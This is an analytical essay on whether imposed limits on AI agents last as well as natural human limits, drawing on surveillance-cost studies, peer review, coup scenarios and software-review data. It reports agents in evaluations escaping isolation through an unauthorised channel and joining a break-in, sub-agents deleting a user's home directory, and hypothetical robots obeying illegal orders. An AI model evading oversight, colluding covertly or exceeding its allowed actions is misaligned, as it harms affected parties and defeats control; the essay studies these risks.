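# Natural and imposed limits on AI agents, and who can remove them

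## The argument and its terms

A clerk in a records office cannot process a million files overnight, and neither can an AI agent capped at a hundred files an hour. On an ordinary day the two limits have much the same effect, because files go through slowly enough that somebody has time to notice a bad order. But the clerk's slowness comes with being a person, so no order from the director can change it, while the agent's lasts only until someone edits a number in a configuration file.

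Institutions such as courts, armies and tax offices rely more than their written rules suggest on the natural limits of their staff, who are slow, expensive, few and apt to refuse. When an organisation gives the same work to AI agents, most of those limits disappear, and it has to decide whether to replace them with artificial ones. One argument is that the artificial limits will not last as well, because whoever can set them can also remove them. Several of the argument's few premises are disputed.

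### Terms

*Friction* is anything that makes an action slower, costlier or dependent on others' cooperation. In *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023), Frischmann and Benesch count even a short delay before a social media post goes live as friction.

*Intrinsic friction* comes from the nature of whoever acts, such as a person's need for sleep, and exists without anyone having decided on it. *Imposed friction* is friction that someone designed and added, and it lasts only while someone maintains it. In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), the legal scholar Harry Surden drew a similar line between latent and explicit constraints. An explicit constraint is deliberate, like a fence built to keep people out. A latent constraint is a by-product of how the world happens to be. For example, court files used to hold social security numbers and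 bank details that anyone could read, but reading them meant going to the records office, making repeated requests to a clerk and searching through thousands of pages, so hardly anyone did it on a large scale. That protection could exist without anyone choosing it, and it weakened once courts put searchable documents online. Intrinsic friction is narrower than Surden's latent constraint because it covers only the actor's own limits, such as slow reading, and not features of the surroundings, such as records being kept on paper.

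*Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018), part of the literature on imposed friction, collects systems that engineers slowed down on purpose. Examples include a stock exchange that sends every order through thirty-eight miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which adds 350 microseconds, and the iPhone, which locks a user out for longer after each wrong passcode. Such designs serve a second aim, such as fairness between fast and slow traders, but look wasteful to anyone who considers only the basic task of matching trades or opening a phone. This matters for who might remove a limit, because a manager who answers only for the basic task will see the limit as merely wasteful.

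An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools. It might search a database, write a program, run it and send on the results. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, describe agents as autonomous systems that act on behalf of human principals, and they expect agents to cut transaction costs dramatically. Removing this kind of friction is much of the reason to use agents.

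An *AI collective* is many AI agents working together or affecting one another, often copies of one model. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with a case from July 2026 in which a collective seems to have formed without anyone setting one up. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents through cybersecurity evaluations and meant them to work in isolation. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up tasks. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

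A *holder* is a person or body that has the power to remove a given limit. *Power to remove* means the practical ability to switch the limit off, weaken it or exempt someone from it, whether or not the holder is entitled to do so. The director, an engineer with administrator access and the company that supplies the software may all be holders of the agent's cap, while nobody has the power to remove the clerk's need for sleep. Agents sometimes get round limits by themselves, as OpenAI's did. That is a serious problem, but it is separate from the argument about holders, which would apply even if every agent obeyed perfectly.

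*Robustness* is how well a limit holds up against someone with power and a motive to remove it. It is different from strictness. A cap of one file a day that any engineer can lift is very strict but hardly robust.

### Friction, prohibitions and incentives

Friction differs from a prohibition, which forbids an action, and from an incentive, which rewards one. In the example of the agent's files, an office rule against processing more than a hundred an hour is a prohibition, and whoever runs the agent can break it and face the consequences. A bonus for teams that stay under a hundred is an incentive. A queue that releases one file every thirty-six seconds is friction, because the agent cannot work faster while the queue runs.

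Surden makes the same contrast with cars. A driver who faces a speeding fine can weigh the benefit of speeding against its expected cost, which is the chance of detection times the chance of conviction times the penalty, and speed if the benefit is larger. If the car's computer caps its speed at 100 miles an hour, the driver has no such choice above that limit. Surden calls this low violability, meaning that people can hardly act against the barrier while it stands. Once somebody undermines the barrier, though, the restraint tends to vanish all at once. A limit can therefore be nearly unbreakable for those it binds but trivial for whoever controls it to remove, as is the case with most software caps.

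The categories overlap in some cases. A tax makes an act more expensive, so it counts as friction under the definition above. Police who enforce a ban also create friction for anyone who wants to break it.

### Levels of friction

It is tempting to sort actions into possible and impossible, or legal and illegal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as Zvi, argues against this in *Levels of Friction* (2025) and offers a scale of seven levels instead:

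- Level 0: automatic, because it is the default, or because others require it or pay for it.
- Level 1: legal, easy to find and widely advertised, with very little in the way.
- Level 2: available and mostly safe, but annoying to get.
- Level 3: illegal or tricky, with some risk of legal trouble or lost status.
- Level 4: illegal, and the authorities will try hard to stop or punish it, as with murder.
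- Level 5: so dangerous that the whole world mobilises against it, as with terrorism or nuclear weapons.
- Level 6: physically impossible, as with perpetual motion.

The scale measures how hard an act is in practice, and the law is only one input. Building a house can be nominally legal and still be at level 3 or 4 if the obstacles are bad enough. Even a one-level change can matter. When America moved sports gambling from level 2 to level 1, participation rose sharply. Zvi would like to see it back at level 2 but doesn't want to ban it. He thinks it is consistent to accept an activity only if it stays annoying to do.

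Zvi holds that friction is bad by default. The exceptions are frictions he describes as load-bearing, where some system depends on an act being tedious. In one of his examples, applying for a job used to take effort, so an employer could advertise a post and read the applications that came in. AI has made applying so easy that, in software, applications through public portals now get nowhere. He says current AI moves many tasks from level 2 to level 1, or in effect to level 0, and he suspects that more capable systems will start moving tasks down from levels 3 to 5. He thinks the remedy is often to introduce a new friction deliberately.

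Handling a million files overnight is level 6 for one clerk, but perhaps level 2 for a director willing to hire ten thousand temporary clerks. Removing a limit is also an action, so it has a level too. If an administrator can lift the agent's cap in a minute, removal is at level 1. If the software requires a second manager to sign off, removal is at level 2, and if a statute requires the cap, it might be at level 3. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, and much of the practical question about imposed friction is how far anyone can raise the level of removing it.

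### The six steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Many institutional safeguards rely partly on human limits that nobody chose.
2. Nobody can switch those limits off by deciding to.
3. AI agents lack most of these limits, so anyone who wants agents to have limits must impose them.
4. Whoever controls an imposed limit can remove it.
5. Competition gives holders a reason to remove it.
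6. So imposed friction is less robust than intrinsic friction.

The conclusion rests on the claims that nobody can switch off human limits, that holders can switch off imposed ones, and that holders have a reason to do so. The remaining premises explain why the comparison matters now. The premises don't prove the conclusion, because people often have both the power and a reason to do something and still don't do it.

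Different authors have stated different parts of the argument, mostly for their own purposes. The reliance on human limits (step 1) has the most support. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. The second mechanism is hard to recognise, they add, because nobody has ever seen it absent. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, applies this idea to political power, arguing that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person would end that need. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, write that for most of history, limited cognition and slow information kept the damage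 from incoherent decisions fairly local and at least partly reversible.

People who write about agents largely agree that agents lack such limits and that somebody must therefore supply substitutes (step 3). Törnberg argues this about science, whose institutions developed around researchers who needed time, had reputations to lose and brought partly independent judgment to each other's work. Agents can work far faster, people can copy or replace them at will, and many share the same systematic errors. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) proposes rate limits, which cap how many actions an agent may take in a given period, so that machines do not outrun human intentions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also proposes automatic circuit breakers for whole collectives of agents.

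The idea that whoever controls a limit can remove it (step 4) appears in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that a sovereign who makes and repeals the laws is not subject to them, because he can repeal any law that troubles him and was therefore already free of it: "he that can bind, can release". Hobbes was writing about someone bound only to himself. His reasoning also fits a company that sets its own rate limit and answers to nobody else about it, but it fits less well when someone else sets the limit or can hold the company to it.

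On competition (step 5), Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that hand substantial control to AI systems. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, participants described teams that recognised a risk but were reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce performance. One said that "everyone knows it is dangerous", but that the team went ahead for the sake of efficiency and dealt with problems as they arose. Such remarks show that the motive exists, but not how often it outweighs concerns about safety.

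### Where the disputes lie

The claim that nobody can switch human limits off (step 2) is probably the most open to objection. Taken literally, it is hard to deny, since no decision will make the clerk stop needing sleep. But the director only needs the files, and can get them by *substitution*, which means escaping a natural limit by replacing the person who has it. The argument depends on the assumption that organisations are already doing this, since otherwise the question of limits for agents would not come up. A defender has to argue that substitution is slow, costly or conspicuous enough that human limits still have an advantage.

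Surden gives a reason to doubt it. He judged latent constraints less durable than law because a new technology can remove them abruptly, without a vote, and often before policymakers have realised that they were relying on them. Ending a legal protection requires somebody to repeal it, and people can see that happen. Surden was writing about search costs rather than human bodies, so the point does not transfer perfectly, but an office that replaces clerks with agents seems much like a court that replaces paper records with a website.

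It is also unclear how much human limits ever protected people. Kulveit and colleagues grant that societies entirely dependent on human labour have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that dependence left people some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

Agents also have some natural limits, such as how much text a model can process at once, but these probably don't protect anyone. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. When the sub-agents reached their text limit, they lost the instructions that had been imposed to limit them and deleted the user's home directory.

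Whether a holder can always remove an imposed limit depends on how many holders there are and what the limit consists of. Hobbes's reasoning is much weaker if two bodies that distrust each other must both consent to removal, or if the limit is built into something no one can edit. Sornette and colleagues point out that finance, aviation and nuclear command all accept friction despite intense rivalry, because a cascading failure would hurt even the fastest mover. Their examples show that competitive pressure does not always eliminate friction, though AI may or may not resemble those fields.

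Even if the conclusion about how long limits last is right, it doesn't establish that they should last. For example, a cap of a hundred files an hour that nobody could lift would still apply when a hospital needed to trace every patient who had received a contaminated drug.

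## How human limits restrain institutions

Many institutional safeguards rely partly on human limits that nobody chose. People are slow, they can attend to only a little at a time, and their labour costs money. Large undertakings need many people to cooperate, and each of them judges things separately. Limited attention is one reason so many people are needed. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) restates an old idea from organisation theory, that no single person can process all the information that bears on a complex problem, so organisations divide the problem among many. They do this to get the work done, but as a side effect, a large decision usually passes through several people who can delay it, refuse it or notice that it is wrong.

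### Speed and attention

Scientific publishing's main safeguard is peer review, which has to keep up with however much researchers write. Törnberg points out that every manuscript creates work for reviewers, while academic careers reward producing research more than reviewing it. Those incentives alone ought to have overwhelmed reviewers long ago. The system held up partly because of a professional norm that people who submit papers should also review them, and partly because research took so much effort that nobody could submit very many, a limit editors never had to impose.

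In a hypothetical field where each paper needs three reviews and the average researcher writes two papers a year alone, the system balances when everyone does six reviews a year. If agents let the same researcher write twenty papers, either everyone has to do sixty reviews, the reviews get worse, or agents do the reviewing too. Törnberg worries that agents can generate scientific claims at scale without any matching growth in reliable scrutiny, and that they have no professional obligations to make up the difference.

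Something similar is now happening in theoretical computer science. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the new rules, an author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each requires a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

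These rules replace checks that the difficulty of writing a paper used to provide. When a proof took months of work, few authors would have come near a cap of five, and a finished paper was decent evidence that its author understood it. Even with the cap, the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. The cap may be too high, since an author who used to submit one paper can now submit five. Some of the extra papers are presumably good, and the totals don't show how many of them exist because of AI. But the committee probably wouldn't ask authors to explain their own papers on video if writing a paper still proved that they could.

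Törnberg proposes an "evaluate-to-publish" rule that links submitting papers to reviewing them. Whoever operates an agent earns credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and each submission uses up credits in proportion to the reviewing it needs. He expects some operators to respond with superficial reviews or to collude, so the reviews would themselves need reviewing. He has a stake in the idea because he runs an experimental journal for AI agents that uses it. The scheme shows how much an institution may have to build to replace a limit that used to exist without any effort on its part.

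### The cost of labour

Police surveillance is the best-measured example. Surden's account of it starts from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that a person has one kind of legal right when other people have a duty to refrain from something. Surden adds that expense can make people refrain as reliably as a duty can. When it does, the person has something that works like a right, although no legislature granted it. He explains that such protections go unnoticed because policymakers have little reason to ask why an unwanted practice is rare. The lack of a law against the practice therefore doesn't show that anyone decided to allow it.

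Surden finds the same pattern in copyright. Legislators wrote copyright law on the assumption that copying was laborious, and then photocopiers, personal computers and the internet made it easy. He interprets digital rights management (technical locks on copying and distributing files) as an attempt to replace the lost natural barrier with an imposed one.

Justice Samuel Alito took a similar view of surveillance in the US Supreme Court case *US v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device to the car, but Alito, writing for four justices, disagreed with that reasoning. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional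 nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant monitoring would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense.

Month-long surveillance cost so much that police reserved it for serious cases, even without a rule requiring them to. Alito thought a legislature might be best placed to write rules for GPS tracking, but he noted that Congress and most states had passed no law on its use by police.

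Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) compares the cost of following a car covertly for four weeks with the cost of tracking it by GPS. It puts an FBI agent's pay and benefits at about $50 an hour. Following a car around a city takes five cars with an agent in each, so that one can keep up whichever way the suspect turns. The agents cost $250 an hour and the cars cost $25, for a total of $275. Over the 672 hours in four weeks, that adds up to $184,800. With a GPS device, two agents spend an hour installing it and another hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service charges about $40 a month, for a total of about $240.

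Dividing one total by the other shows that the team costs 770 times as much as the device. (Bankston and Soltani print "nearly 775".) The ratio depends on how long the surveillance lasts, because the team's bill grows by the hour and the device's hardly changes. For *h* hours within a single month, the ratio is 275*h*/240. It is 27.5 for one day, and the device is already cheaper before the first hour is up. The same estimates cover several other methods:

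| Method | Agents on duty throughout | One day | 28 days | 28-day cost as a multiple of GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | 5 | $6,600 | $184,800 | 770 |
| One car following a radio beeper | 2 | $2,720 | $70,760 | 295 |
| GPS device | 0 | $240 | $240 | 1 |
| Phone location data from Sprint | 0 | $30 | $30 | 0.125 |

The row for the beeper shows that the saving comes from using less of the agents' time. A beeper is also an electronic tracker, but its signal reaches only a few miles, so two agents have to stay near it day and night. Using one costs a little over 60 per cent less than using the five-car team, and the cost falls much further only when nobody has to be on duty. Agents' time accounts for $250 of the team's $275 an hour, so the old protection was almost entirely intrinsic friction.

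The estimates overstate the gap because they leave out the price of the equipment and the labour of going through the results. In 2014 somebody still had to read the tracks and decide what they meant, which is work that AI agents can do.

The later growth in police use of geofence warrants fits Alito's picture of cost as a filter. These warrants order a company to hand over data on every phone that was near a given place at a given time. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Part of this growth must reflect police forces hearing about a new technique. A judicial officer had to approve each warrant, but this requirement did not keep the number down.

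In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that police carry out a search when they obtain a person's phone location data from Google, even for a short period. The ruling came ten years after the first geofence warrant and left open whether the warrant in the case was valid. Alito dissented, partly because the police had obtained only about two hours of data. Google had meanwhile moved the data from its servers to users' devices and said it could no longer answer geofence warrants. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that many other apps still collect their users' locations.

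Bankston and Soltani had proposed a quicker test. If a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper than the previous method, courts should treat its use as a violation of a reasonable expectation of privacy. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. But a court could apply the test as soon as the price fell, without waiting to see how police used the technique.

### Many willing hands

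With enough money, an institution can hire more people to follow a car, but some projects need people who might refuse at any wage. The coups in Forethought's report are an example, because even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse, resign, strike or tell a journalist. Constitutions also depend on people's ability to refuse, more than their wording suggests. A court can declare a president's order illegal, but the ruling has little effect unless soldiers and officials act on it.

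The number of people involved matters as well as their conscience. Suppose that a plot fails if any participant reveals it, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. With twenty participants, the plot stays secret about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). With three hundred, it stays secret only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), even though each person is still very unlikely to reveal it. The calculation assumes that participants decide independently, which is often false.

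Forethought warns that AI workers could replace all these people, but it does not assume that the AI systems would obey leaders blindly. It expects pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms, and considers how this could go wrong. In one scenario, a government facing a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey him, and the military is in a hurry. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. The robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. In another scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, and the president replaces them with more AI systems.

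If AI workers can take over strikers' jobs, strikes lose their force. A ruler's own supporters also lose leverage. Past dictators had to keep at least some generals and officials content, but a ruler with a loyal AI workforce could replace even the people who helped carry out the coup.

Forethought's April 2025 report concerns AI systems much more capable than those of the time, which armies and governments would also have to deploy in important roles. Its argument rests on incentives and invented scenarios, with no recorded case of an AI workforce replacing the people a ruler needs. The report also notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so seizing power may take fewer willing people than the argument suggests. Governing a country afterwards takes far more people, and their refusal to cooperate has probably protected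 people most at that stage.

Forethought wants developers to set rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups. Refusal would then remain, but as an imposed limit that depends on whoever trains the systems.

### Independent judgement

The multiplication of probabilities that makes large plots likely to leak also makes review useful. If three reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 30 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. If one teacher taught them all the same wrong method, the figure could be close to 30 per cent. Juries, second medical opinions and peer review all rely on people having somewhat different blind spots, which arise without design from their separate lives and training.

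Human reviewers in one field share textbooks and fashions, so they are only partly independent. Agents that share a model could be much more alike, so Törnberg would draw reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and have them record their assessments before seeing one another's.

Waites gives a reason to be less pessimistic about another kind of independence, in which checkers are kept from seeing certain information. Human organisations often want this. For example, a bank forbids its advisers to share what they know with its traders, and a journal hides authors' names from reviewers. These arrangements depend on compliance, because employees can still talk and reviewers can search for the paper's title. Software can deny an AI agent access to the documents, so that it cannot consult them even if told to.

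Waites applied this principle to a system for writing documents. One agent drafts a text. A second has the sources and checks whether they support the draft's claims. A third judges whether the draft is coherent and well argued without seeing the sources, so it cannot use them to fill gaps in the text. Across 474 tasks, the checking agent classified 52 per cent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Quality scores rose by 79 per cent on average between the first submission and the accepted version, over a little more than four rounds. When given an impossible task, the system first tried to invent the content, then moved over five rounds towards declining the task and proposing alternatives.

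These are observations of a working system, without a comparison group, and the system itself produced the quality scores. All the agents ran on one family of models, so they had different information but much the same underlying judgement. Software can separate information better than people can, at least until an administrator changes the access settings. It is harder to give agents the differences in training and experience that human reviewers already had.

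### When human limits fail or protect the wrong people

A critic could accept all these examples and still doubt that human limits restrain institutions much. As Kulveit and colleagues concede, states that depended entirely on human labour have committed genocide. The organisers of the 1994 Rwandan genocide needed a great many participants and found them. One possible reason is that fear, propaganda and the habit of obeying orders push everyone in the same direction at once, whereas the calculation about the leaking plot treats each person's decision as separate. Three hundred frightened people may be barely more likely than one to produce a refusal. Needing many people restrains a ruler only to the extent that those people decide for themselves.

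Human limits also protect bad arrangements. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, local officials across the American South resisted for years, using the same ability to withhold cooperation that Forethought values in soldiers. The expense of surveillance shields criminals as well as everyone else. In *Chatrie*, a man robbed a Virginia credit union, and the police still had not identified him from witness interviews and camera footage when they applied for the warrant more than three weeks later. Human limits hurt science too. Törnberg notes that journals had limited room and had to direct readers' scarce attention, so they selected for importance as well as soundness, and replications and negative results were hard to publish.

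Step 1 still holds, because it requires only that safeguards rely partly on human limits, and a safeguard can rely on something that often fails. A better test of reliance is what happens when the limit disappears. The evidence of reliance is good for the cost of labour, where the price of tracking a suspect collapsed and the Supreme Court has since had to rule on two new methods. It is fairly good for speed, where a conference has had to write rules it never used to need. It is weaker for the reliance on willing people, since no state has yet tried to govern without them. It is mixed for independent judgement, because software can do part of the job better than people did.

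The objection does weaken the idea that institutions should restore every limit they lose. Surden wrote in 2007 that barriers of this kind stop harmless and even desirable conduct along with the conduct that people want to prevent. He proposed that when a technology removes such a barrier, policymakers should work out which conduct was harmful and restrict only that. For court records, this could mean putting the files online without the social security numbers, instead of sending everyone back to the clerk's counter.

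## Whether human limits can be removed

Step 2 of the argument holds that nobody can remove human limits just by deciding to. Suppose the director still wants the million files done by morning. Ordering the clerk to stop needing sleep would be *abolition*, which is impossible. Providing coffee, training and a simpler form would be *weakening*, which works only in part because the clerk would get through more files but still have limits. Giving the files to an AI agent would be *substitution*. This is the hard case, because the clerk's limits stay the same but no longer affect how many files get done.

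### Abolition and weakening

Abolition needs little discussion, since even Hobbes's sovereign can't repeal sleep.

Institutions often weaken human limits. Armies have given soldiers and pilots amphetamines to keep them awake, although the lost sleep still affects them later. Offices weaken the limits on attention by dividing work. If each clerk checks one line of every file, the office handles more files per clerk, but each case needs the cooperation of more people. So weakening one human limit can make an institution depend more on another, though a clerk who sees only one line is less likely to notice that the whole case is wrong.

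The best-known military example is the reluctance to kill. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall wrote that only 15 to 25 per cent of American riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a typical engagement. The army later trained recruits to shoot at man-shaped targets that popped up without warning, instead of at bullseyes. Dave Grossman's *On Killing* (1995) credits such training with raising the share who fired to about 55 per cent in Korea and over 90 per cent in Vietnam.

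If those figures are right, training nearly removed a deep human limit. But in 1988 the historian Roger Spiller found no sign that Marshall had ever collected the statistics his claim required. Soldiers may have been much less reluctant to fire than Marshall thought, in which case training had less to overcome. Even if Grossman is right, an army needed years to change one response to one kind of situation. The soldiers still got tired and could still refuse to fire on a crowd at home.

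### Friction in war

The early nineteenth-century Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the difficulties that separate real war from war on paper. In the 1990s some American officers expected sensors and computer networks to remove most of it by letting commanders see everything on a battlefield. Watts (2004) argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* that they were wrong, because friction comes from the limits of human bodies and minds, from information too dispersed for anyone to have all of it in time, and from the way small differences can change the outcome of a battle.

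He thinks human limits alone would make friction impossible to eliminate, and probably very hard to reduce for long, as long as people are involved. A person can absorb only so much in a given time, and under stress people ignore more data and mistake more noise for information. Better equipment reduces friction in one place, but friction then grows somewhere else. For example, commanders who can see more may feel pressed to make life-or-death decisions faster, and an army that relies on digital networks gives its enemy more opportunities to deceive it.

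Watts compares the 1991 Gulf War with Germany's conquest of France and the Low Countries in 1940. The American-led coalition had satellite images and aircraft that tracked vehicles over huge areas, but he judges that friction hampered it about as much as it had the Germans. He concedes that friction is very hard to measure, so this is a rough judgement. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024) takes a similar view of newer technologies, including autonomous systems, which seem to reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and perhaps add new ones.

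Some of this friction would survive even if no people fought. Watts describes a simple computer model of combat that James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa built at the RAND Corporation. Two sides lose troops at every step and call in reinforcements depending on how the battle is going. When one side starts with 500 troops, the other can win with as few as 884 and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changes several times in between. When the researchers fixed the reinforcements in advance, the reversals generally disappeared. An army of AI agents that reacted to events would presumably face the same unpredictability, which might disrupt a general's plans but wouldn't stop an illegal order the way a soldier's refusal can.

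Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) also treats human limits as important, but predicts that technology will erode them. Alexander describes contests in which whoever sacrifices some other value to get ahead wins, until everyone has sacrificed it and nobody is ahead. He names four things that hold such contests back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination. In one of his examples of physical limits, a slaveholder would like to save money by denying his slaves food and sleep, but can't because starved and exhausted people get little done. This limit gives the slaves some protection, but stimulants could weaken the need for sleep, and robots that need neither food nor sleep could replace the slaves.

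*Technology will destroy human nature* makes a similar prediction about constraints in people's minds as well as their bodies, arguing that people who shed them will outcompete those who keep them. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic, because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish, and assuming even slightly less selfishness would change the conclusion. This is a reasonable point about whether people would remove a limit once they could, but it doesn't address the claim that technology will enable them to.

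Watts argues that people will continue to have limits, and Alexander argues that more and more work will be done without people. They could both be right, so they disagree less than they appear to. Which point matters more depends on how much of people's work AI agents have taken over.

### Substitution in software work

Software is the best place to look for evidence, because programmers adopted AI agents early and their tools record nearly everything they do. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague can review before it is added.

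In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many.

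| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The human limit is still visible in these records. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People had not become any faster at reading code carefully. The company kept up by having AI do more of the review and, towards the end, by approving some changes automatically.

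The number of pull requests without a human reviewer grew more than the percentages suggest, because the total also grew. If the 89 per cent applied in early 2025, then 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human reviewer at that time. By the end of the period, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start, and about 99 of the 310 had no human reviewer, nine times as many.

This does not seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects and incidents. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit its use, so most firms have probably changed less. The developers also did not adopt the tools at random. The more conservative estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. On that estimate, other changes over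 the period account for the rest of the doubling.

A larger set of pull requests shows a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. By the end of the period, at least 17 per cent of them involved AI. People formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate for those with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors classed as fleet operators, who presumably run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it had been only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request, including those with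 no trace of AI, so reviewers may be paying less attention in general.

After review, software still has to be released and find users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times their previous level, commits (saved bundles of changes) to 2.8 times, and pull requests to 2.5 times, but releases of finished software rose only to 1.3 times. App marketplaces received more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

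Demirer and colleagues attribute this fading to people at the later stages, who still have to review the code and launch the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of an earlier stage and human effort at the next. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort, and a very high one would mean that either can stand in for the other. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose that the two count equally, and call the supply of code *X*, human effort *H* and finished output *Y*. Then

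*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it to 1.26, and no amount of code will raise it any further. To double output, the later stage would need at least 59 per cent more human effort, however much the agents wrote.

That ceiling supports step 2 only if *H* stays fixed, as the formula assumes. The human limit moved from writing code to reviewing and launching it, and it still restrains the whole process. But the ceiling rises if agents can also do the reviewing, as they increasingly did at the company with the doubling target. Demirer and colleagues say the constraint may loosen if AI takes over later stages or writes code that needs less review.

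Google's figures also suggest that people are still a limit, although they no longer have to write most of the code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates three quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and human developers then review it. In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't measure how much attention people gave each change, which can be very little, as silent approvals show.

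At the company with the doubling target, substitution was not especially slow, costly or conspicuous. Doubling output in ten months is slower than editing a configuration file but faster than passing most legislation. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, reached $856 per developer, far less than an engineer's pay. The change was also fairly easy to miss, because the company measured success by merged pull requests, and that number rose whether or not a person had read them. This is close to Surden's worry that a natural protection can disappear before anyone realises they were relying on it.

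### The natural limits of AI agents

AI agents also have natural limits: they run on chips that are in finite supply, the chips need electricity, each response takes time, and somebody has to pay for it all. These limits count as intrinsic friction, since nobody designed them as safeguards. But a holder with enough money can ease most of them, while money can't remove a person's need for sleep. Replacing people with agents might therefore do more than exchange one natural limit for another.

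A model produces its answer piece by piece, which limits how fast a single agent can get through a long chain of dependent steps. Response time matters least for large volumes of work that divide into separate parts, because an operator can run more copies of the agent, as OpenAI did in its July 2026 evaluations. A director with a million unrelated files could do the same.

Running cost could restrain agents in the way that it once restrained police surveillance. The company in the study by He and colleagues shows how weak that restraint can be. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold per developer, from a starting point of $42. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times over the same months, so spending per pull request went up more than tenfold. The company simply paid. It could have set a budget for each developer, but that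 would have been imposed friction, and the company would have been its holder. (The figures don't show whether the price of a given piece of work rose or fell, as developers may have been giving the tools much more to do.)

Computing capacity and energy are harder to expand. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a shortage limits how many agents can run in the world until more are built. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and a few cloud companies own many of the data centres. Any of these companies could restrict what it sells, but that limit would be imposed, because it would depend on the company's decision.

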